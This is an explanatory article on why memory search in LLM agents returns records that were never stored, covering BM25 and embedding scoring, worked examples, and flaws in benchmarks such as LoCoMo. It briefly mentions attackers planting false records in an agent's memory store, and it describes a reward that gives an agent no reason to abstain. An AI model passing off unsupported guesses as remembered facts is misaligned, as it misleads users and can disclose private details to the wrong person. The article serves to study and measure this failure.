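# Hallucinated recall in retrieval-augmented agents: why memory search returns things that were never stored, and which checks catch it

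## What agent memory stores, and what counts as hallucinated recall

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in steps. At each step, the model reads what has happened so far, including the results of earlier actions, and picks the next action, such as sending a message or calling a tool. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and by itself it keeps nothing between conversations, so many developers give their agents a memory store, a collection of records outside the model that the agent can search.

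With such a store, an assistant can tell its user in June what meeting time she agreed to in April, but it can also give her a time she never agreed to. The search looks for text that resembles the question, and most stores hold something slightly similar even when they don't hold the answer. The language model that reads the results may then report the closest record as a memory. Hallucinated recall is an answer presented as remembered when no valid record in the store supports it.

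Agent memory grew out of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers. In *Memory in the LLM Era*, a comparison of twelve memory systems, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by content. RAG mainly draws on outside knowledge, while agent memory holds what came up in the interaction itself, such as a user's preferences, past events and decisions. This makes errors in agent memory harder for the model to notice. A model that retrieves a wrong page about the French Revolution has some chance of spotting the mistake because its training data covered the subject, but that data included nothing about a particular user's meetings.

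### From a message to an answer

Wu and colleagues divide a memory system into four stages. Extraction turns messages into records. The simplest systems archive each message with its timestamp, while others have a language model write short summaries or break the text into triples of subject, relation and object. Management then merges, updates or removes records, though two of the twelve systems, MemoChat and MemGAS, have no explicit updating step. Storage saves the result, usually with an index to speed up search. These first three stages can finish long before anyone asks a question.

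Retrieval is the fourth stage, and *CALMem* (2026) describes a typical version of it. The software converts the question into an embedding (explained below), compares it with every stored embedding, drops records that score under 0.4 and returns at most the five best. A language model, called the reader model, receives these records and the question in its prompt and writes the answer. The prompt contains nothing else from the store, so the reader model cannot determine from the prompt alone whether the search missed a better record or none exists.

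The number of searches per question varies between agents. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) examines agentic search, in which the model chooses what to search for, how many queries to issue and whether the results are good enough. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes both extremes. MIRIX searches all six of its databases for every query, while MemGPT lets the model decide when to search. The scoring inside each search is much the same whether or not the model controls the searching.

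### How a search scores records

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The model that produces it has learned to place texts of similar meaning close together. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Because embeddings reflect meaning, a search can find a match that shares no important words with the question. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026) gives the example of "Are you seeing anyone?", which embedding search can link to a question about Caroline's marital status.

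BM25, the standard keyword score, adds up a weight for each question word that occurs in a record, and rare words weigh more than common ones. Repeats of a word add less and less, and the score also corrects for the record's length. BM25 is better than embeddings at matching exact names. For a question about a trip to the Amalfi Coast, it can find records that contain that name, whereas embedding search might return any memory about travel, as *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* points out. Hybrid systems run both searches and combine the rankings. Of the twelve systems that Wu and colleagues compared, eleven use embeddings, and four of those add keyword matching.

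Whichever score a system uses, the last step is usually top-k retrieval, which returns the k records with the highest scores, however low those scores are. *CALMem* sets k to 5 by default, Wu and colleagues set it to 10, and other tests go up to 20. A score cut-off, like the 0.4 in *CALMem*, can shorten the list, but without one the search returns all k records. Hu and colleagues, who call embedding search the default in most agent memory frameworks, warn that "forced top-K retrieval" often brings in noise and "spurious recall".

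In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) made 60 requests for facts that their store did not hold. Every search method without a gate, a rule that withholds records or the answer when some test fails, put another person's value of the requested type into the prompt all 60 times. They made the requests deliberately hard, using people with the same name and near-identical facts about them, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. It does show that nothing in the ranking step itself prevents this error.

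### Four records and five failures

A very small store is enough to tell the failures apart. It holds four records:

1. "Alex Chen's standup is at 9:30" (March)
2. "Alex Chen's standup moved to 10:45" (April)
3. "Maria Lopez is allergic to shellfish"
4. "Daniel Brooks runs the Lisbon office"

A standup is a short team meeting. Deng and Sinchaisri's opening example uses the same change of time. For the third failure below, suppose the user also works with a second Alex, Alex Moreno, whose meetings have never come up. For the fifth, suppose the user only ever said that Maria dislikes shellfish, and the extraction step turned this into an allergy.

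| Failure | Question | Hallucinated recall | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent entity | What is Nora Brooks allergic to? | Shellfish | No record of Nora Brooks |
| Absent attribute | What is Maria Lopez's blood type? | O negative | No record of her blood type |
| Wrong entity, same name | When is Alex's standup? (meaning Alex Moreno) | 10:45 | No record of Alex Moreno's standup |
| Superseded value | When is Alex Chen's standup? | 9:30 | 10:45 |
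| Record false when written | Does Maria Lopez have any allergies? | Yes, shellfish | No record of an allergy |

The question about Nora Brooks shares the word "allergic" with record 3 and the surname with record 4. A keyword search with k set to 2 returns those two records, so the reader model sees an allergy and the surname Brooks in separate records. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses similar test questions. In one example, the store holds a profile of Yuki Tanaka, who refuses to eat shellfish, and the question is "Does Noah Brooks eat shellfish?" As more records were retrieved, the reader model sometimes wrote that it did not remember the person, then answered from someone else's habits. All four memory systems tested still did well on these questions overall.

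Maria's blood type is a different problem, because the retrieved record is about Maria and is medical. A check that only looks for her name in the store would pass the question. No record contains a blood type, so "O negative" can only come from the reader model, which makes this failure the closest to plain invention.

Misattribution is using a record about one person or thing to answer a question about another. Attributing Maria's allergy to Nora is one example. The two Alexes are a harder case, because record 2 fits every word of the question and only the user knows which Alex she meant. Adding Alex Moreno's standup time to the store would not resolve the ambiguity, because both times could then reach the prompt and the reader model would still have to pick one.

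The superseded value, "9:30", was the correct answer in March. The time of Alex Chen's standup has since changed. This time is a slot, meaning one changeable attribute of one entity. Records 1 and 2 resemble the question about equally, so a search may well return both. Deng and Sinchaisri define stale exposure as the share of prompts that give the reader model at least one superseded value. The model may still answer 10:45 when given both times, so exposure does not always cause an error. Deng and Sinchaisri score the prompt separately from the answer because a correct answer can hide that the prompt also contained the old value.

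Memory search can't detect that a record was false when written, because the record concerns the right person, gives a value for the right attribute, and no later record has replaced it. Such records are not rare. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) report that the accuracy of extracted records was below 62 percent in every system they could score on this measure.

A record is valid for a question if it faithfully reports what someone told the agent or what the agent observed, concerns the entity and attribute in question, and has not been replaced by a later record. It may support an answer by inference. Leaving aside the fifth case, the agent can answer "Should I order prawns for Maria?" from record 3, although the word "prawns" doesn't appear there. Validity does not guarantee truth. If Alex Chen moves the standup to 11:00 and tells nobody, the agent still recalls correctly when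 it answers "10:45", even though that time is now wrong. Deng and Sinchaisri similarly call a stored fact "active" for as long as it counts as current in the store, whatever has happened outside.

*TASK Memory* (2026) divides errors in using a stored memory into three kinds: attributing it to the wrong entity, giving an old version after a revision, and answering from training instead of from a correct memory. The first two correspond to misattribution and the superseded value. But the definitions assume that the store holds a correct memory, and the test for the wrong-entity error uses questions that the model answers correctly without memory, so they largely exclude private facts that nobody told the agent, such as Nora's allergies.

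### Inventing facts, and missing real ones

Language models also make things up when no search is involved. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls wrong answers "confabulation" when they persist no matter what one changes at the time of answering. The proposed cause is that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or cannot access it. Hu and colleagues describe a similar silent failure in agents with a memory store, in which the agent overestimates what it already knows, never starts a search, and makes up the missing information.

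Hallucinated recall usually has a traceable source. "Shellfish" came from record 3, and the model would have been much less likely to produce it if that record had stayed out of the prompt. So there are more places to intervene: in the store, in the search, or between the search and the answer. The risk is that a user who asks where a wrong answer came from can get a genuine quotation from a real record about somebody else.

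Chen and colleagues make a related distinction between memory hallucinations, which arise while a system stores, updates or retrieves information, and generation hallucinations, which arise while the model writes. They add that the first often cause the second. Most cases in the table involve both stages. The search returns an unsuitable record and the reader model turns it into a statement, so it is not obvious which of the two caused the error or which to fix.

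The opposite error is missing a record that exists, as when the user asks about Maria's allergy and the agent answers that it has no information. Garg and colleagues trace such losses to three operations. Summarising can strip out a detail, for example by turning "deathly allergic to peanuts" into "allergic to peanuts". Storage can fail if the system rejects "Dan likes burgers" as a contradiction of "Dan likes pizza". Retrieval can rank the right record too low. On the 3,467 questions of the smaller *HaluMem* set, six systems gave wrong or fabricated answers to about 15 to 30 percent, and left about 18 to 35 percent unanswered because a memory was missing. Omissions outnumbered wrong answers in all six. The wrong answers come from every stage of the pipeline, including bad extraction, so the 15 to 30 percent does not measure only hallucinated recall from mismatched records.

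Both errors bear on abstention, which means declining to answer because the store does not hold the answer. An agent should abstain when asked about Nora Brooks but not when asked about Alex Chen. An agent that always abstained would never produce a hallucinated recall but would be useless, so Deng and Sinchaisri report results for answerable and unanswerable requests separately. They count a system as abstaining when its search passes on no records, whereas *MemFail* requires the reader model to write that it has no information about the person. The first does not guarantee the second, because a reader model that receives no records can still make up a time.

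### Among the hallucinations of agents

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) sorts agent hallucinations into five types by where they occur: reasoning, execution (choosing and calling tools), perception, memorization, and communication between agents. Memorization hallucinations occur when an agent assumes its memory is accurate without checking, and so relies on outdated, fabricated or conflated memories. The survey divides these into retrieval errors and update errors. Its example of a retrieval error is close to the standup case. A user asks for tomorrow's meetings, the store holds one for today at 10:00 and one for tomorrow at 1:00, and the agent lists both as tomorrow's. In its example of an update error, the user cancels tomorrow morning's meetings and the agent clears the whole day.

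Most hallucinated recall falls under the survey's retrieval category. The causes it lists there include ranking methods that return content that only "appears similar" and slow index updates that leave old records retrievable. The false record about Maria starts earlier, with what the survey calls inaccurate information writing. The superseded value can come from either writing or retrieval, since the system may have failed to retire record 1 or the search may have returned it anyway.

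Lin and colleagues argue that hallucinations do more damage in agents than in systems that only produce text, because the errors pass through more steps and can end in an action. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the small store illustrates it. If an assistant only states "9:30", Alex Chen's colleague can object. An agent with access to the calendar assumes the time is correct, books the room for 9:30, sends the invitations and moves a client call to make space. If it saves its own messages, it may also write the old time back to the store as a new record, dated later than the correct one.

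Misattribution can also breach privacy. Deng and Sinchaisri point out that a fact from one relationship can end up in a prompt for a message to another person with the same name. If the agent drafts and sends that message itself, it can disclose private information to the wrong person.

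## Why similarity search returns a match for something that was never stored

Top-k retrieval selects records only by the order of their scores. If every score were halved, the reader model would receive the same records. The result therefore doesn't show whether the best record is a good match or just the least bad one.

Deng and Sinchaisri measured how often a search without a gate returns nothing. They built a separate store from each of the ten long conversations in LoCoMo, a public collection, and asked each store twenty questions from each of the other nine conversations. No store held the answer to any question it was asked, but the search returned no records for only 7.3 percent of the 1,800 questions (about 130). For the rest, it returned up to six facts from an unrelated conversation.

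These questions should be easy to reject, since they concern other people's lives. Deng and Sinchaisri don't explain why a few of them, about 130, returned no results. Their search relies on keyword matching, and keyword indexes normally look up only records that share a word with the question. Most likely, these questions had no usable word in common with anything in the store. If so, the search returned nothing because no words matched, without detecting that the answer was missing.

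### A name that no record contains

The BM25 score of a record d for a question q is a sum over the words w of the question:

BM25(q, d) = Σ idf(w) · (k₁ + 1) · tf(w, d) / [tf(w, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · len(d) / avglen)]

Here tf(w, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the record, and len(d) / avglen is the record's length relative to the average. The constant k₁ limits how much repetitions of a word can add, and b sets how strongly the score favours short records. The weight of a word, idf(w), depends on how many of the N records in the store contain it. If n of them do, then

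idf(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Deng and Sinchaisri use a version of this formula that also counts matches in separate name fields, with k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

In this example, an agent searches the four-record store from the previous section with the question "What is Nora Brooks allergic to?" Keyword searches usually drop very common words such as "what", "is" and "to", which leaves "Nora", "Brooks" and "allergic". With length normalization off (b = 0), a word that occurs once in a record adds exactly its weight to that record's score.

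| Question word | Records that contain it | Weight | Adds to record 3 (Maria's allergy) | Adds to record 4 (Daniel Brooks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | none | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Brooks | record 4 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| allergic | record 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The 1.20 is ln(1 + 3.5/1.5). "Nora" has the largest weight of the three words because it is the rarest, but the formula multiplies that weight by the number of times the word occurs in a record, which is zero for every record. The name that should decide the match therefore has no effect on any score. Each record would keep the same score if the question were "What is Brooks allergic to?"

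Records 3 and 4 tie, so a search with k set to 2 returns both. Length normalization breaks the tie unhelpfully, ranking record 3, Maria's allergy, first. Not counting common words, record 3 has four words and record 4 has five, so with Deng and Sinchaisri's constants record 3 scores about 1.26 and record 4 about 1.15.

A stored answer would have scored much higher. If the store had a fifth record, "Nora Brooks is allergic to penicillin", that record would score 3.14 without length normalization, and records 3 and 4 would drop to 0.88. However, a score as low as 1.20 doesn't prove that the answer is missing. Record 3 answers the question "Which food makes Maria ill?" but also scores 1.20, because "Maria" is the only word they share.

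### One embedding for the whole text

For two embeddings q and d, with qᵢ and dᵢ as their individual numbers, cosine similarity is

cos(q, d) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² · √Σdᵢ²)

Every record has an embedding, so every record gets a score, even if it shares no words with the question. Unlike a keyword search, which occasionally finds no match, an embedding search therefore always returns something.

An embedding also has to fit the person, the subject and everything else in the text into one list of numbers. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) call this a representation bottleneck in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*. The embedding model processes the question and the record separately. This makes the search fast, because the system can compute the embeddings of all records in advance. But the search compares only the two lists of numbers, so no step compares "Nora" in the question with "Maria"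 in the record.

A simplified calculation shows how little a name can affect similarity. Suppose two records differ only in the name, and each embedding is the sum of a shared part c and a name part, though real embeddings don't divide this neatly. If the two name parts have the same length |n| and are at right angles to c and to each other, the cosine similarity of the records is |c|² / (|c|² + |n|²). When the name part accounts for a tenth of each embedding's squared length, records about two different people still have a similarity of 0.90.

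Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, measured the effect on real text. They took plot summaries of books, each under 250 words, and made 20 versions of each by replacing every character's name throughout with a randomly chosen one. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all 190 pairs of versions. Across twelve embedding models, the averages ranged from 0.75 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open model, to 0.91 for Google's Gemini model.

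Manchanda and Shivaswamy conclude that names move embeddings too much. They want a search that recognises the same plot under different names, so their ideal similarity score is 1. A memory store needs nearly the opposite, because the same statement about someone else is a different fact, so 0.75 to 0.91 is high. It is harder to say how high, because embedding models differ in the scores they give to unrelated texts. Changing a name may also move the embedding of a one-line record further than that of a plot summary, which has far more text around its names.

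Another test by Manchanda and Shivaswamy is evidence that names can strongly affect embeddings. They wrote ten sets of three short texts: an original, a paraphrase with different names, and a text with the original names but a different meaning. They scored the models by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase gets a higher similarity to its original than a randomly chosen text with the same names does. Of the 14 models, 13 scored below chance, which is 0.5, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 0.09. In one set, the original has Alejandro running to the store for a cold drink. A different model gave it a similarity of 0.58 with a text in which Hiroki does the same, and 0.69 with one in which Alejandro has given up buying cold drinks. The sample is small, and they designed the texts to put names and meaning in conflict, but the results show that a shared name can outweigh a shared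 meaning.

Embeddings capture names, but cosine similarity combines the name and the subject into a single number, so a record can score high through either. A record of Maria's allergy can rank first for a question about Nora's allergies because the subject matches, and for a question about Maria's blood type because the name matches. An embedding model that gave names more weight would make the first error less likely and the second more likely.

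### Details that embeddings miss

Embeddings can also lose details other than people and places. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) introduces CapRetrieval, a test with 3,024 short image captions, 404 search phrases and a relevance label for every phrase-caption pair. Most of the phrases are plain, such as "fried chicken" or "watermelon". A search for "purple flower" returned captions about purple butterflies, and a search for "subway" ranked a caption about a high-speed train ticket above captions that mentioned subway stations. Embedding searches also missed some captions that contained the exact search phrase.

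BM25 did better than a small embedding model on 40 percent of phrases that name a single entity and worse on 28 percent. This was the only type of phrase on which BM25 came out ahead. Over the whole test, every embedding model beat it, scoring 76 to 87 out of 100 on a standard measure of ranking quality, against 67 for BM25. People who did part of the test scored 98. The captions are in Chinese, and the test covers only the ranking of captions that exist. But if a search for flowers ranks butterflies above them, it will certainly still return butterflies when no flowers are stored.

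The same paper describes an attempt to fix this by training the small model on keywords and summaries that a language model had written for each caption. The small model's score rose from 79 to 92, higher than the scores of models many times its size. On two other tests, which use product titles and video titles, its score fell by four to five points. Training on keywords alone lowered those two scores even more, apparently because the model had learned to match each detail without learning which detail mattered most. After keyword-only training, a search for the second season of the television series *Alone* could rank titles that matched "season 2" above titles that matched the series.

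Narrower training can separate identities much more sharply. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda, 2026) tests models on deciding whether two records describe the same person or business. It uses 2,000 test sets built from invented names and addresses, each with a reference record, the same entity written differently, and a different entity that looks similar. The two small embedding models scored the true match at least 0.10 higher than the similar-looking entity in 61 and 64 percent of cases.

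In their individual examples, All-MiniLM-L6-v2 gave "Belnori Navigation Guild" and "Belori Navigation Guild" at the same address a similarity of 0.92. It gave two people named Parisa Dervishi, one in Papua New Guinea and one in Slovakia, a similarity of 0.77. The true match for the first, written as "Parisa D.", scored only 0.72. Much as in the case of the two Alexes, the search ranks the wrong person with the full name above the right person with a shortened one.

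After training on about 6,000 similar sets, the two models reached the 0.10 gap in 98.6 and 93.1 percent of cases. The score for the Dervishi in Slovakia fell to 0.39, and the score for "Parisa D." stayed at 0.71. The gain is large, but Narayana and colleagues generated the training and test records by the same method. They also tested only how well the models separate records, not how well the models still search ordinary text. Training cannot fully remove an ambiguity in the data, which treat "Socety" for "Society" as a misspelling of the same firm but "Belori" for "Belnori" as a different firm. A user who mistypes a colleague's name produces the kind of difference that the trained model treats as a change of identity.

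### Rare names, then and now

The weakness with names first drew wide attention through EntityQuestions, a 2021 dataset of simple questions about entities, many of them obscure. Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, tested old and new systems on it by counting how often the top 20 Wikipedia passages included one with the answer. BM25 succeeded on 71.2 percent of the questions, while DPR, an influential early system for searching by embeddings, succeeded on 56.8 percent. DPR did better on Natural Questions, a more general dataset, with 79.3 percent against 59.1 percent for BM25.

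Later embedding models have closed this gap, so embedding search no longer simply fails on rare names. On EntityQuestions, bge-base reached 71.0 percent and e5-base 72.4 percent, about level with BM25, and both remained far ahead of it on general questions. Yamada and colleagues built a system on bge-base that looks up the names in a text and feeds stored information about each entity into the text's embedding. It reached 76.8 percent. A similar version built on the older BERT model did much better than BM25 on well-known entities, but only about as well on the rarest ones.

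Much less of this progress carries over to personal memory. A newer model can do better on an obscure village because its training data included some text about that village, but no public text covers a user's colleague. Yamada and colleagues' system computes its information about an entity from Wikipedia passages that link to it. A developer could do something similar with the records that mention Maria Lopez, but there are no records of Nora Brooks to use. EntityQuestions also measures whether a search finds a passage that exists, so a better score means fewer misses. It doesn't measure what a search returns when there is no such passage.

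### The right subject, but no answer

A search for Maria's blood type can find the right person and a related subject without finding the answer. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a close equivalent with tables in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*. For each of 209 questions, they prepared one table that contains the answer and several siblings from the same source that don't. To make a sibling, they removed a column that the question needs, deleted 30 to 70 percent of the rows, or drew a new selection of rows, always leaving out the evidence for the answer. They then checked that no other table in the 637-table collection could answer the question.

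The best embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0 percent of the questions, but ranked the table that could answer the question first for only 18.2 percent. When it found the right group, it therefore picked the right table about 27 percent of the time. A random pick within the group would succeed 22 percent of the time, or 30 percent if siblings with a missing column were excluded. A model from the same series with less than a tenth of the parameters also ranked the right table first for 18.2 percent of the questions, so the larger model's size did not improve this result.

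Every question in the test has a table that answers it, unlike an unanswerable question to a memory store. But for 82 percent of the questions, the search ranked some other table first, so deleting the table with the answer wouldn't have changed the top result or its score.

Two further experiments help to explain this. In one, Tian and colleagues wrote out each table row as a sentence, then cut it down to the columns needed to identify the row. The share of questions for which a mid-sized Qwen3 model ranked the right table in its top five fell from about 80 percent to 70 percent. The extra columns had given the embedding more to match, even though they weren't needed to identify the row. In the other experiment, they numbered the rows and shuffled the values within each column, so that the table kept all its words but assigned them to the wrong rows. The same model still ranked the target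 table first for 31.4 percent of the questions, compared with 37.1 percent before the shuffle. Similarly, if a memory store were shuffled so that Daniel Brooks had the shellfish allergy and Maria Lopez ran the Lisbon office, its embeddings as a whole might look much the same.

These tables are far longer than a typical memory record, at roughly 7,000 tokens (word fragments) each, and long texts dilute the relevant detail. When Tian and colleagues cut the tables to a sixteenth of their rows, the mid-sized model improved from 17.2 to 25.4 percent, but none of the three models in that experiment scored above 26 percent. Real sibling tables gave a similar result. On 217 tables from a company, split by things like time period or department, one model found the right group for 94.8 percent of the questions but the table that could answer the question for only 14.3 percent.

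These embedding models were trained to find related text, so a model trained to find answers might do better. Tian and colleagues tested this in two ways, and the larger gain came from a reranker, a different kind of model that reads the question and a candidate together and scores the pair. When a reranker rescored the ten best tables from the embedding search, the answerable table came first for 57.4 percent of the questions. The reranker has the same size and pretrained starting point as the 8B embedding model, so scale doesn't explain the difference. Reading both texts together lets a model check a name or condition in the question directly against the record, which separate embeddings can't do.

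Shah and colleagues explain that using such a model for the whole search would require a separate pass over every record for each new question, because none of the work can be done in advance. In practice, the model reorders a shortlist from a faster search. It can't recover a record missing from the shortlist, and unless the system also sets a minimum score, it still ranks one candidate first when all of them are unsuitable.

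Tian and colleagues also trained a small embedding model with the answerable tables as correct matches and their siblings as wrong ones. Its score on their test rose from 18.2 to 49.3 percent. But on the company's tables, it ranked the answerable table first for only 6.5 percent of the questions, less than half the rate of another model without such training. It also became much worse at general table search. Training on the company's tables transferred just as poorly to their test, and training on a simple mixture of the new data and general table-search data didn't achieve both gains. A developer who trains a model on one user's records has reason to test it again on the next user's.

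### What a combined search repairs

A combined search has to merge two ranked lists, which Deng and Sinchaisri do with reciprocal rank fusion. This method scores each record by its position in each list, with more credit for higher positions, and doesn't use the original scores. The top record in a list therefore gets the same credit whether it is a good match or a poor one. If Maria's allergy comes first in both lists for the question about Nora, it also comes first in the merged list, and its merged score doesn't show how weak either match was.

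The effect shows up in Deng and Sinchaisri's controlled benchmark. When the search covered only current facts, BM25 put the right value into the prompt for 89.1 percent of requests, and the combined search for 94.9 percent. But the combined search also put a value belonging to someone with the same first name into 15.1 percent of prompts, compared with 12.0 percent for BM25. When the searches also received the name of the person the user was writing to, both found the right value every time, but the combined search still let in more values from the wrong person, at 15.7 percent against 12.8 percent.

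In the table test, adding BM25 to the mid-sized Qwen3 model raised the share of questions with the answerable table in first place from 17.2 to 21.5 percent. This was the best mixture Tian and colleagues found, with nine parts embedding score to one part BM25. With BM25 alone, the share was 0.5 percent, probably because they had reworded the questions and column names to remove shared vocabulary. Even with the mixture, most of the gap between finding the right group and finding the right table remained.

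Keyword search helps most when the embedding search has ranked a record with the right name too low, as with the captions that contained the exact search phrase. It can't help with Nora Brooks, because a name that occurs in no record adds zero to every keyword score. Keyword search alone sometimes returns nothing, but a combined search without a cut-off always returns records, because its embedding half ranks every record, even those that share no words with the question. Such a search would presumably have returned records for all 1,800 of the unanswerable LoCoMo questions.

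## Questions with no stored answer, and how benchmarks score them

A memory search returns records for nearly any question, but some questions lead to false memories far more easily than others, depending mostly on whether the store covers the subject. An out-of-scope question is about a subject the store doesn't cover, such as the boiling point of ethanol when every record is about colleagues. An in-topic unanswerable question is about a subject the store covers, but no record contains the answer.

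In-topic questions with no stored answer are usually one of three kinds. Some swap a name, asking about one person when the fact was recorded about another. Some rest on a false premise, such as a cancellation that never happened. Others ask for an attribute that nobody has mentioned. The table gives BM25 scores for one question of each kind on the four-record store, with length normalization off.

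| Kind of question | Question | Best-scoring record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | When is Alex Chen's standup? | 1 and 2 (the two standup times) | 2.08 |
| False premise | Why did Alex Chen cancel the standup? | 1 and 2 | 2.08 |
| Attribute never mentioned | What is Maria Lopez's blood type? | 3 (Maria's allergy) | 2.41 |
| Swapped name | What is Daniel Brooks allergic to? | 4 (Daniel's job) | 2.41 |
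| Out-of-scope | What is the boiling point of ethanol? | None | 0 |

The question about the cancellation gets the same scores as the answerable question because no record contains "cancel". The user has also stated the cancellation as a fact, and the reader model has two real records about the standup to build an explanation on. A good answer corrects the premise by saying that there is no record of a cancellation and that the standup moved to 10:45. Answering only "I don't know" avoids a false memory but leaves the user believing that Alex cancelled the meeting.

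The score for the blood type question comes entirely from Maria's name. It is higher than the score for the answerable question because "Maria" and "Lopez" each occur in only one record, while the words about the standup occur in two.

The swapped name is harder to catch than the question about Nora Brooks because Daniel's name is in the store. Record 4 matches his name and record 3 matches "allergic" with a score of 1.20, so a search with k set to 2 returns both. A check that looks for Daniel's name would find it.

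For the ethanol question, a keyword search returns nothing, and an embedding search returns records that are hard to mistake for an answer. Garg and colleagues recorded a similar mismatch for a question about the colour of blood exposed to air. The search returned a single memory, about the birthplace of fortune cookies, but the reader model did not use it and correctly answered bright red.

The most dangerous questions are therefore those worded most like a stored record. Their matches score as high as real answers, so a minimum score strict enough to remove them would remove real answers too. The matching record also often contains a value of the right type. "Shellfish" is a plausible answer to a question about Daniel's allergy, whereas a fact about fortune cookies is not a plausible answer to one about the colour of blood. Changing one word of an answerable question is enough to create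 a question like this, because the other words still match.

This also affects how much work a test takes to build. Deng and Sinchaisri got 1,800 unanswerable questions with almost no work by asking each store about other people's conversations. Most of those questions were far from anything in the store. For in-topic questions, someone has to write each one to be close to something stored, then check that the store doesn't answer it.

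### "Adversarial" usually means misleading

Memory benchmarks often label such near misses "adversarial", which usually means only that the question is misleading. An honest user who confuses two colleagues can ask the same question. In security research, the word implies an attacker, such as someone who plants false records in an agent's store.

Garg and colleagues use "adversarial" in both senses. They write that memory-injection attacks expose "adversarial rather than benign failures", but they also describe their own datasets, which contain no attacks, as adversarially designed. A high adversarial score on a test like theirs is not evidence that a system can resist planted records.

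Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, classify unanswerable requests more broadly. Their framework, UAEval4RAG, generates such requests for a given collection of documents and sorts them into six categories. Three of them apply directly to memory:

- Out-of-database requests are sensible questions whose answer isn't in the collection.
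- False-presupposition requests assume something untrue, like the cancelled standup.
- Underspecified requests leave out something needed to answer them, like "When is Alex's standup?" from a user who knows two people called Alex.

The other three are nonsensical requests, requests that need a kind of input or output the system can't handle (such as video), and requests that raise safety concerns. Whether the system should answer these doesn't depend on what is stored. An agent might rightly refuse to tell a stranger about Maria's allergy even though record 3 contains it. A single refusal rate over all six categories therefore mixes hallucinated recall with different problems.

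The out-of-database category is also too broad for diagnosing a memory search. The questions about ethanol, Maria's blood type and Daniel's allergy all belong to it, but their best BM25 scores range from 0 to 2.41. Peng and colleagues' scoring method is more useful. It measures how often a system declines to answer separately from how often its response is acceptable, so correcting a false premise or asking which Alex the user means can count as a good response.

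### LoCoMo's adversarial questions

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a benchmark with 1,986 questions about ten long conversations, each between two people. Of these questions, 446 (22 percent) are adversarial. Many of the adversarial questions attribute a fact about one speaker to the other. In one conversation, Melanie says that a charity race made her realise that self-care is important. The adversarial question is what Caroline realised after her charity race, and the system should respond that the conversation doesn't mention this.

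There are only two speakers, so both names appear throughout the store. "Caroline" barely helps distinguish one record from another, while "charity race" directly matches Melanie's remark.

The data file stores the trap answer to this question, "self-care is important", in a separate field and leaves the usual field for the correct answer empty. Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, found that 444 of the 446 adversarial questions have an empty reference answer. The other two are yes/no questions.

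LoCoMo's own evaluation code doesn't need that field. It gives the model two options, the trap answer and "Not mentioned in the conversation", and marks the response correct if it contains "not mentioned" or "no information available". A model that picked at random would get about half the questions right. The test is also easier than what a memory agent normally faces, because real users don't offer "not mentioned" as an option. If someone reuses the phrase check with open questions, a valid refusal such as "I have no record of that" counts as wrong.

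### Why LoCoMo's adversarial scores are hard to compare

The empty field distorts the results when a script scores adversarial questions like all the others. Tanguturi describes one such script and locates it in the code repository of Mem0, a widely used memory system. Its matching function returns "false" whenever the reference answer is empty, so a system that answers "I don't know" about Caroline's race gets the same zero as one that answers "self-care is important". Even a perfect system couldn't score above 1,542 out of 1,986, or 77.6 percent.

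Tanguturi's conclusion that the adversarial rates in the literature don't measure refusal at all goes too far, because a fault in one script doesn't affect results from others, such as LoCoMo's own. Tanguturi also promotes a competing benchmark, on which Tanguturi's own system scored 96 percent, compared with 8.8 percent on part of LoCoMo. But the fault itself follows directly from the code the paper prints.

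Mem0's position was public before Tanguturi's paper came out. In a May 2025 dispute over an 84 percent score claimed for Zep, another memory system, a Mem0 co-founder wrote that LoCoMo scores should cover only the four non-adversarial categories. Following that rule avoids the fault, because the affected questions never count. The co-founder also specified that both the correct answers and the total should come from those four categories. Counting correct adversarial answers without including the adversarial questions in the total could raise a score by up to 29 percentage points.

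Many researchers leave the category out. *ENGRAM* (Patel and Patel, 2025) excludes it "following common practice". *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (Zheng, McKee and colleagues, 2025) excludes it because the questions lack "ground truth labels". The labels are missing from the data field, but the right response is still known. With two exceptions, it is to say that the conversation doesn't contain the answer.

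Leaving these questions out can affect training as well as scores. Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to search a memory store, using 191 answerable questions from one LoCoMo conversation. The model earned a positive reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and it lost a point if it never submitted an answer. Submitting "I don't know" would earn nothing, the same as a wrong guess. Since a guess might be right, this reward gives the model no reason to learn to abstain. Their evaluation also excludes the adversarial questions, so it can't show whether the model became more prone to false recall.

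For name-swap questions, *EVOLVEMEM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) removes people's names from the question, searches again by topic, and adds the results to those of the original search. For the question about Caroline's race, this makes the search more likely to find Melanie's remark. The reader model might then correctly attribute the remark to Melanie, or it might repeat it as Caroline's.

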